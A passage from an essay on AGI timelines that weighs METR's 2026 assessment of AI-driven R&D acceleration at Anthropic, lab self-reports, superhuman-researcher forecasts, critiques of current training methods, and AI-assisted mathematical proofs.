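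Four months is a short period, however, and the work changed during the year. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents succeeded more often. A task that would take a person an hour in October may therefore be harder than an hour-long task in June, so the measured horizon could stay flat while the agents improved. To separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents, a company would have to keep a fixed sample of real tasks and run each new model on it.

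Naam's evidence weakens the uplift model less, because uplift already reflects whatever time engineers lose to failed attempts and messy work. A forecaster who concludes from it that present uplift is only 1.2x would get May 2029 from Kokotajlo's formula instead of May 2028. Naam also had to leave out Anthropic because, he complains, it hasn't published comparable data. Some of his critics think Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies, but neither he nor they can check without that data.

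## Could AI speed up its own development and shorten the wait?

AI progress comes from research, and AI is getting better at research. If AI comes to do most of it, each generation of models will help produce the next one sooner, and several years of progress at the old pace may take only one. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. Forecasters who extend a trend usually assume instead that whatever drives it will continue as before.

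Suppose Karpathy was right that AGI was ten years away in October 2025, at the pace of progress then. If the pace had immediately doubled and stayed there, the wait would be five years. If it were twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the first two years would bring six years' worth of progress, and the remaining four years' worth would take six months. AGI would then arrive in April 2028. So someone could agree with Karpathy about which problems are unsolved and how hard they are, and still expect AGI much sooner.

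In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how quickly AGI would transform the world. She thinks many people who aren't very worried now expect AGI soon, but expect its real-world effects to come slowly. She suggests asking how many years of human-paced progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. For AI research itself, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months.

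### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders knew little about how much AI was speeding up the labs beyond what the labs chose to publish. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

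METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

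When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make 1.4 the better figure for Anthropic. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case combining all developers' models would be misleading and the higher estimate would still hold.

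The case for acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. The unreleased models don't fit that reading.

Labs usually get better models by using more computing power to train them, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

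The 80% is a judgement by a few people, some of whom disagreed with each other, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions.

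METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic described its progress more cautiously in public than in private, which counts against the suspicion that it showed METR whatever made it look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's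 July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The result surprised people who follow this closely, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If progress ran at twice the pace from October 2025 onward, Karpathy's ten years would end in October 2030. That assumes benchmark scores at one company can represent progress on everything on his list. METR studied tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and it doesn't know how far the result applies to messier work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which they took to mean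 that this could change soon.

### What the labs report about themselves

The labs have published a lot about how their researchers use AI, but most of it measures activity rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

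A better measure is how often the AI succeeds. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, though nobody has audited any of these figures.

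In September Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research AI was doing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned each category a level on the scale.

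By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

That is very fast growth, but having Claude grade Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. Claude's share of the work may also overstate its share of the progress, because the tasks it leads may be easier or less important. METR's remark about the most important parts of training suggests that they are.

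OpenAI's best-known figure, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, is that its research teams were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this is the time agents spend running, divided into eight-hour days. A night an agent spends on an idea that doesn't work counts in full, so the figure doesn't show that research is three times as fast.

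Spending on agents has risen quickly too. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day in November. A company wouldn't allow that much spending if it got nothing back, but the researchers don't pay the bill themselves, so the spending doesn't show that each of them gets $23,000 worth of research. OpenAI said in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures like these, and that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

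### From twice as fast to a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published its November forecast. Lifland and colleagues first isolated AI's contribution and estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Roughly the same figure follows from METR's measurement of 1.9 on Anthropic's index, which is 0.9 above the old pace of 1. Adding 80% of that 0.9 to the old pace gives about 1.7.

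This was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It was also far outside what the group had expected in August, when even Kokotajlo's version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The authors then used several methods to estimate the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
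| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of AI-led work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if AI research can run away on software improvements alone | Some time in 2027 |
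| The full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do nearly any job that requires only a computer, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they must expect the two to arrive close together, perhaps only months apart. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although the authors want such a slowdown.

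The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use numbers from the same company. The February date is the weakest. Its forecasters kept only the part of their model that had matched events, which they had considered very unlikely in August. They say they don't yet know why the model went wrong. Because it has just missed by this much, it may also be wrong about what happens next, in either direction.

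The dates also depend on the curve used to extrapolate. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August. If it kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead all the work in about February 2028. But adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. An S-curve through the same two figures passes 90% by February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, lies between these, with Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

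The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't need AI to speed up research any further. If the past year's pace continues, it still gives SAR by the end of 2027. To reject it, a sceptic has to doubt either that the pace has doubled or that SAR is so close, because doubting runaway growth isn't enough. Mowshowitz, a mild sceptic, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

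### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

To double the overall pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, and researchers mainly speed up the first. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and algorithms now improve *k* times as fast, then

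overall pace = *s* × *k* + (1 − *s*)

To double the overall pace, *k* has to be 3 if algorithms supply half of normal progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

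rate of improvement in algorithms = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI adds no compute for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of *k*, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's final guess is that each researcher must be getting about ten times as much done. If the speed-up then compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

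Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which fits this well. However, self-reports are weak evidence. When staff reported 4x in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that this should mean the company would be just as happy with staff who had no AI but worked four times as fast. Redwood considered this very unlikely. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

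People can also be right about their speed and still overstate its value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people who used AI tools typically thought that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour, but they may not have thought the chart was worth an hour of work.

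Self-reports can also be falsely reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because of the small sample and how the questions were asked. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

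### The bottleneck sum

Cotra's tenfold uplift is also hard to square with a simple calculation. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *a*, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*)

Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and coding becomes eight times faster. A job that used to take 16 hours would now take nine, with one hour of coding and eight of everything else, so the researcher would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other eight hours would remain, so the researcher could never be more than twice as fast.

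| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 8 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 2.9x | 4x |
| 90% | 4.7x | 10x |

To reach 10x, AI has to speed up almost all of the work. Anthropic's index allows a rough check. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led in August had taken no human time, people would have had to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. That seems unlikely, since AI was mostly a collaborator on that work. Claude's share had probably risen by October, but it still seems more likely that the uplift was well below 10x and that something else explains part of the acceleration.

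The sum assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, but people do more coding when it becomes easier. A researcher who once had to choose carefully among eight ideas can have an agent code all eight. By Anthropic's count, its engineers now produce eight times as much code as before. With coding as half the job and a fixed mix of work, they could have produced at most twice as much. Much of the extra code may be padding, but probably not all of it. If coding and other work combine in the way Cotra assumes for labour and experiments, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, and productivity has no fixed ceiling as code output grows.

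Experiments are a tougher bottleneck, because running the eight programs takes chips, which are scarce. AI can ease that shortage by making code more efficient, as Anthropic's training-code test shows. But a 52-fold gain on a test is surely much harder to repeat on code that experts have already spent years optimising.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the sceptics, since METR had much more information than they do. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the sceptics can't see which ones METR considered.

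### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that current models are less useful than they look because they can't learn on the job, but in November he changed his mind about how long this limitation would matter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

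His main reason is how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem two years later. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI is much better at proving things than at asking deep questions or founding new fields. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred settled conjectures. AI labs mainly want to know whether a change makes the model better. A machine that tested thousands of possible changes and kept the ones that worked would be very useful to them, even if it never explained why they worked.

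Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas says someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already worked out important parts of it. AI is very good at this sort of discovery, which takes persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

The example is persuasive about where the ideas came from, but less persuasive about how easy they were to find. The right combination is easy to see in hindsight, but in 2015 there must have been many other promising ones, and somebody would have had to train a model to test each. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas checking an idea about training may take a large number of chips, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. AI can therefore search through mathematics with much less computation than it needs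 to search through possible designs for AI.

Patel answered his critics eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who uses AI all day at work, objected that they had seen nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't even edit his videos. But his argument only requires AI to be good at AI research. Once it is, he expects as much progress in a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models should be better at everything, including video editing.

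Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that a machine can only improve a score once someone has found something worth scoring. She thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas such as "good judgement" into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, then found many other uses for them.

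Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The finding seems to support Wu, but Patel points out that the data improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Human researchers can do that work without expertise outside AI, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too.

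This answer is good for text but less convincing for work that people have hardly written down, such as how a good manager handles a difficult employee, because there are few records to filter. METR's November tests also give some support to Wu's first objection, as its staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed.

### Why Erdil still says 2040

Ege Erdil expects AGI to take a long time, even though he works at Google DeepMind and knows what labs are doing. In the debate Patel hosted, he said he differs from Kokotajlo mainly over the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI could keep improving itself by making better use of a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months.

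Even complete automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI's capacity for research grows. Suppose AI does all the research, the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the amount of research AI can do in a given time. If each improvement needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and six take a little over three years in total. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and six take nearly 21 years.

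Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in the first case, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that a large acceleration will probably follow. Once it does, he expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

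METR's result should move Erdil's side somewhat, because a loop that was already running into rapidly diminishing returns would be unlikely to double the pace. But a single large productivity gain that then levels off could also produce one year at twice the pace. Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, offers another explanation in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training*, but Tadepalli thinks the computing power used for *experiments* probably contributed. A lab that gives its researchers more chips for experiments will find improvements faster even if its AI is no more helpful than before. Such a lab would also need much less than Cotra's tenfold uplift to double its pace, which would fit the bottleneck calculation better. This doesn't disprove METR's 80%, but without the redacted evidence,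 outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration depends on the supply of chips.

Tadepalli's stronger point is about what comes after SAR. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that can do everything else, because that may require data from the outside world that research inside a lab can't supply. METR measured how fast Anthropic is approaching automated research, so its result isn't evidence for or against that further step. The AI Futures Project treats the step as a continuation of the same kind of progress, and its 35% to 65% estimate for TED-AI depends heavily on that assumption. Its SAR forecast doesn't, and is better supported.

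Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 differ enough to test soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. If AI development stayed near twice its old pace throughout the year, that would fit Erdil's view better, while reaching four or five times the old pace would fit Kokotajlo's. People outside the labs will only find out if the labs let someone measure the pace again.

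## Do current methods lack something AGI needs?

Companies build today's language models in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Reinforcement learning then improves its performance on particular tasks. Kokotajlo expects the remaining weaknesses to disappear fairly soon after AI takes over AI research. Several well-known researchers think some of these weaknesses come from the method itself, so more data and computing power won't remove them. They disagree with one another about what is missing and whether AI needs a few additions or a fresh start.

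### What the critics think is missing

Karpathy's objections are the mildest. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents of October 2025, besides having poor memory and using computers clumsily, were "not multimodal enough", meaning too limited with images, sound and other material besides text. He also thinks reinforcement learning, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw", is a terrible way to learn, though better than what came before. As Understanding AI explains, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

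The straw really is narrow. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a verdict of right or wrong carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A person who fails can look back over the work and often find the step that went wrong. Karpathy expects a major change to how models learn that will let them do something similar, "and then I think we need three or four or five more." Four to six such changes in ten years would mean one every 20 to 30 months.

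Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the first stage of training. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say without feedback on whether it is true. He wants AI to learn as animals do, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting throughout their lives. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics does let a model learn from some consequences of its actions, but only on tasks that its developers have prepared, and the model stops learning when training ends.

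Yann LeCun thinks models should learn by prediction, but text is the wrong thing to predict. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data how actions change a situation. They predict a simplified description of what comes next, because most of the detail in a scene, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

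LeCun has also argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer does so less than once in 20,000 attempts.

Gary Marcus wrote in a 2025 New York Times article, quoted by Understanding AI, that these systems "have always been prone to hallucinations and errors". He has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but make mistakes on unfamiliar ones. He proposes combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules, as a calculator does.

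The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are more concerned with the claims people make about the technology. In 2021 they and two colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how often they co-occur, without reference to meaning. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term AI has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and translate are "all purpose-built", she writes, and giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. Gebru has objected that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no specification to test against. Their criticism applies to forecasts that don't define AGI, such as "AGI 2027", but it doesn't help predict how capable the systems will become.

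### What the 76% doubted

People who think AGI is far off often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the 475 researchers thought "scaling up current AI approaches" (the society's phrase) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

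The question was about a method and had no date in it, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2028, after one new idea, could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2150. It also isn't clear what "current approaches" included. The first reasoning models had appeared only about six months before the results came out. Some respondents may have counted them as a new approach and others as a continuation of existing ones.

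The survey is good evidence that most researchers didn't believe more computing power alone would be enough. But the labs also keep changing their methods. Karpathy would presumably have answered with the majority, and he still estimated that AGI was ten years away.

Voss also mentions François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In 2024, Chollet said that the industry's focus on language models had set back AGI by five to ten years. Unlike the survey answer, this claim is about timing. It implies that the field would be much closer to AGI if it had spent its effort elsewhere, which is very different from thinking that AGI is impossible or centuries away.

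### Why a model doesn't learn on the job

The item on Karpathy's list that people discuss most is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as an employee does. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Each step of training changes them slightly:

new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient

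The gradient shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed a little, and *η* sets the size of the step. Once a company releases the model, it normally stops updating the weights. From then on, a response depends on the weights, which are the same for every customer, and on the context, which is the text the model is given. When a conversation ends, the context is discarded and the weights are unchanged.

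Companies have several reasons to leave the weights unchanged. The most important is that training a network on new material alters weights that its old skills depend on, so it can lose those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can prevent much of it by mixing old material with the new, but doing that every evening for every customer is expensive. Separate weights for each customer would also be costly to store and run, while training shared weights on every customer's data could reveal one customer's secrets to another. And if the weights kept changing, safety test results would soon be out of date.

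Long contexts and written notes can replace a good deal of this learning. An agent can record what it learns about a project and read the file the next day. For facts, this can be better than changing the weights. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per weight, so the weights can't store most of that text in detail, whereas the model can look up text in its context word for word.

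In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, notes let thousands of agents build on one another's discoveries without requiring any change to their weights. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents worked in groups and exchanged messages within each group. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts. Partway through, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, so the experiment doesn't show what notes would have achieved alone.

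Notes work less well for things that people know but can't easily write down. After a year in the job, a good assistant can tell which of the boss's urgent requests are really urgent, and an editor can see at a glance that a paragraph is wrong for the magazine. An agent could store hundreds of such decisions, but it would have to find the relevant ones each time and work out again what they had in common. It may also write down a mistaken lesson and keep following it.

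Researchers made some progress in 2026 on changing the weights safely. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published in January by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes one method. They give a model a worked example, let it answer with the example in view, and then train the same model to answer that way without the example. Because the model learns from answers in its own style, it forgets much less than with ordinary training on examples. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. But the researchers chose the skills and supplied the demonstrations, whereas an employee has to notice what is worth learning while working.

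The State of AI Report's prediction about agents that improve after a month with customers assumes that their weights stay fixed. The report therefore seems to expect better memory and notes to come before learning that updates the weights.

An AI may not need continual learning to be very useful, either. When Karpathy's interview came out, Willison agreed that agents able to learn like employees weren't coming in 2025, but pointed out that good coding agents had already arrived. A coding agent can reread the whole project each time and run the tests to check its changes, but few other jobs leave such a complete record.

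### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the critics' claims about reasoning, because sounding plausible doesn't make a proof correct. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) uses Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. She counts about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. One of the 13, a candidate quantum theory of gravity that a physicist developed over months with GPT-6 Astra, isn't a theorem, but most are results that a computer or a mathematician can check.

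| Month in 2026 | Problem | Answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in geometry | False | An OpenAI model |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture, in algebra | False | Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | They can | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how hard some computing problems are | False | OpenAI's AI |
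| November | The Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are distributed | True | Claude |
| November | The exponent that measures how hard it is to multiply large matrices | Exactly 9/4 | OpenAI's AI |

People did different amounts of the work in each case. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff chose the problem and asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. This persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The agents found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, getting faster without limit while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

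How independent the agents were is disputed. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year and had been putting their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also says the proofs differ significantly. In November the pair announced a stronger result. OpenAI's version had used an outside force to make the fluid break down, and Pagel explains that the pair's needs none.

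Alpöge took a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Only three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis.

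The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and ran it through several independent checkers.

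### Proving and asking

In August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even complete automation of proof would leave the most important work in mathematics to people. He ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above proving things. There are more possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would still need to know which ones to try. And nobody could even state the questions that probability theory answers until mathematicians developed it in the 17th century.

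Ord measures how much of the work lies in the question. A conjecture that might be true or false contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, which is the answer. That is correct as a measure of information, but it doesn't measure the effort of finding the answer, which took about 90 years for Navier–Stokes.

He claims there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask good questions, because nobody has a good test for it. For the same reason, developers have no good training data or automatic reward for teaching it. The later results don't overturn this, since people had chosen the famous problems long before. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations also supports his claim.

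But Ord's case is weaker than it was in August. A long proof depends on many intermediate claims, which have to be picked from the same enormous number of possible statements, so the AI systems must be good at choosing smaller results that help with larger ones. Claude has also produced a result that nobody had asked for. When it failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, it came back with a related new theorem and offered to write it up. This is a small example, and recognising a publishable by-product is still much easier than inventing probability theory.

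Mathematicians disagree about how much is left. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of the subject. Bessis (2026) is closer to Ord, and begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". The Riemann proof is unfinished by that measure, because no human has read it through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

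Patel argues that if Ord is right that AI can't ask powerful questions, then AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, so the ability may matter less than people assume. This is a good answer for any job in which someone else can supply the question, but it is less convincing for jobs that consist largely of deciding what to do, because it shows only that AI didn't need the skill in mathematics.

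### Which doubts survive

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors does not hold as a general limit. If one in a million of the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes had taken the agents off course, they would have made 130,000 such errors, and his formula would put the chance of a correct proof at practically zero. But the formula assumes that errors can't be corrected. Agents can check one another's work and abandon failing attempts, so most mistakes only slow them down. These proofs don't weaken his case for world models, because none of them required an AI to predict what would happen in a kitchen or on a building site.

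Marcus's claim that neural networks break down on unfamiliar problems also looks wrong for mathematics, since these proofs weren't in the training data. He could fairly reply that Lean is symbolic software, the kind he recommends. That reply is weaker for Navier–Stokes, where Lean was used after the agents had their argument. His complaint about errors still holds for work that can't be checked as strictly, such as legal briefs.

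It is hard to see how a system that merely repeated likely strings of words could have produced any of this, so "parrot" no longer usefully describes what these models can do, whatever one thinks about meaning. Bender's remark about purpose-built systems doesn't fit them well either. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Claude Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that Anthropic also sells for programming and office work. These results don't weaken Bender's criticism of vague definitions.

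The results are harder to count for or against Sutton. Models that began by imitating human text went well beyond anything in it, which he would not have expected. But much of their skill probably comes from reinforcement learning, his own field. The results don't affect what he and Karpathy say about learning on the job, since a mathematician's agent can finish its work without learning about an employer over time.

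### A dead end or a few missing parts?

These arguments have very different consequences for the date of AGI. Sutton and LeCun think the present method can't reach AGI. If they are right, we can't predict the date by extending the trend in language models' time horizons, because it depends on when another method works. That might take decades, but it might not. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of language models, and eight years later a successor solved a Millennium Prize problem. A rival method would also start with far more chips, money and trained researchers than GPT did.

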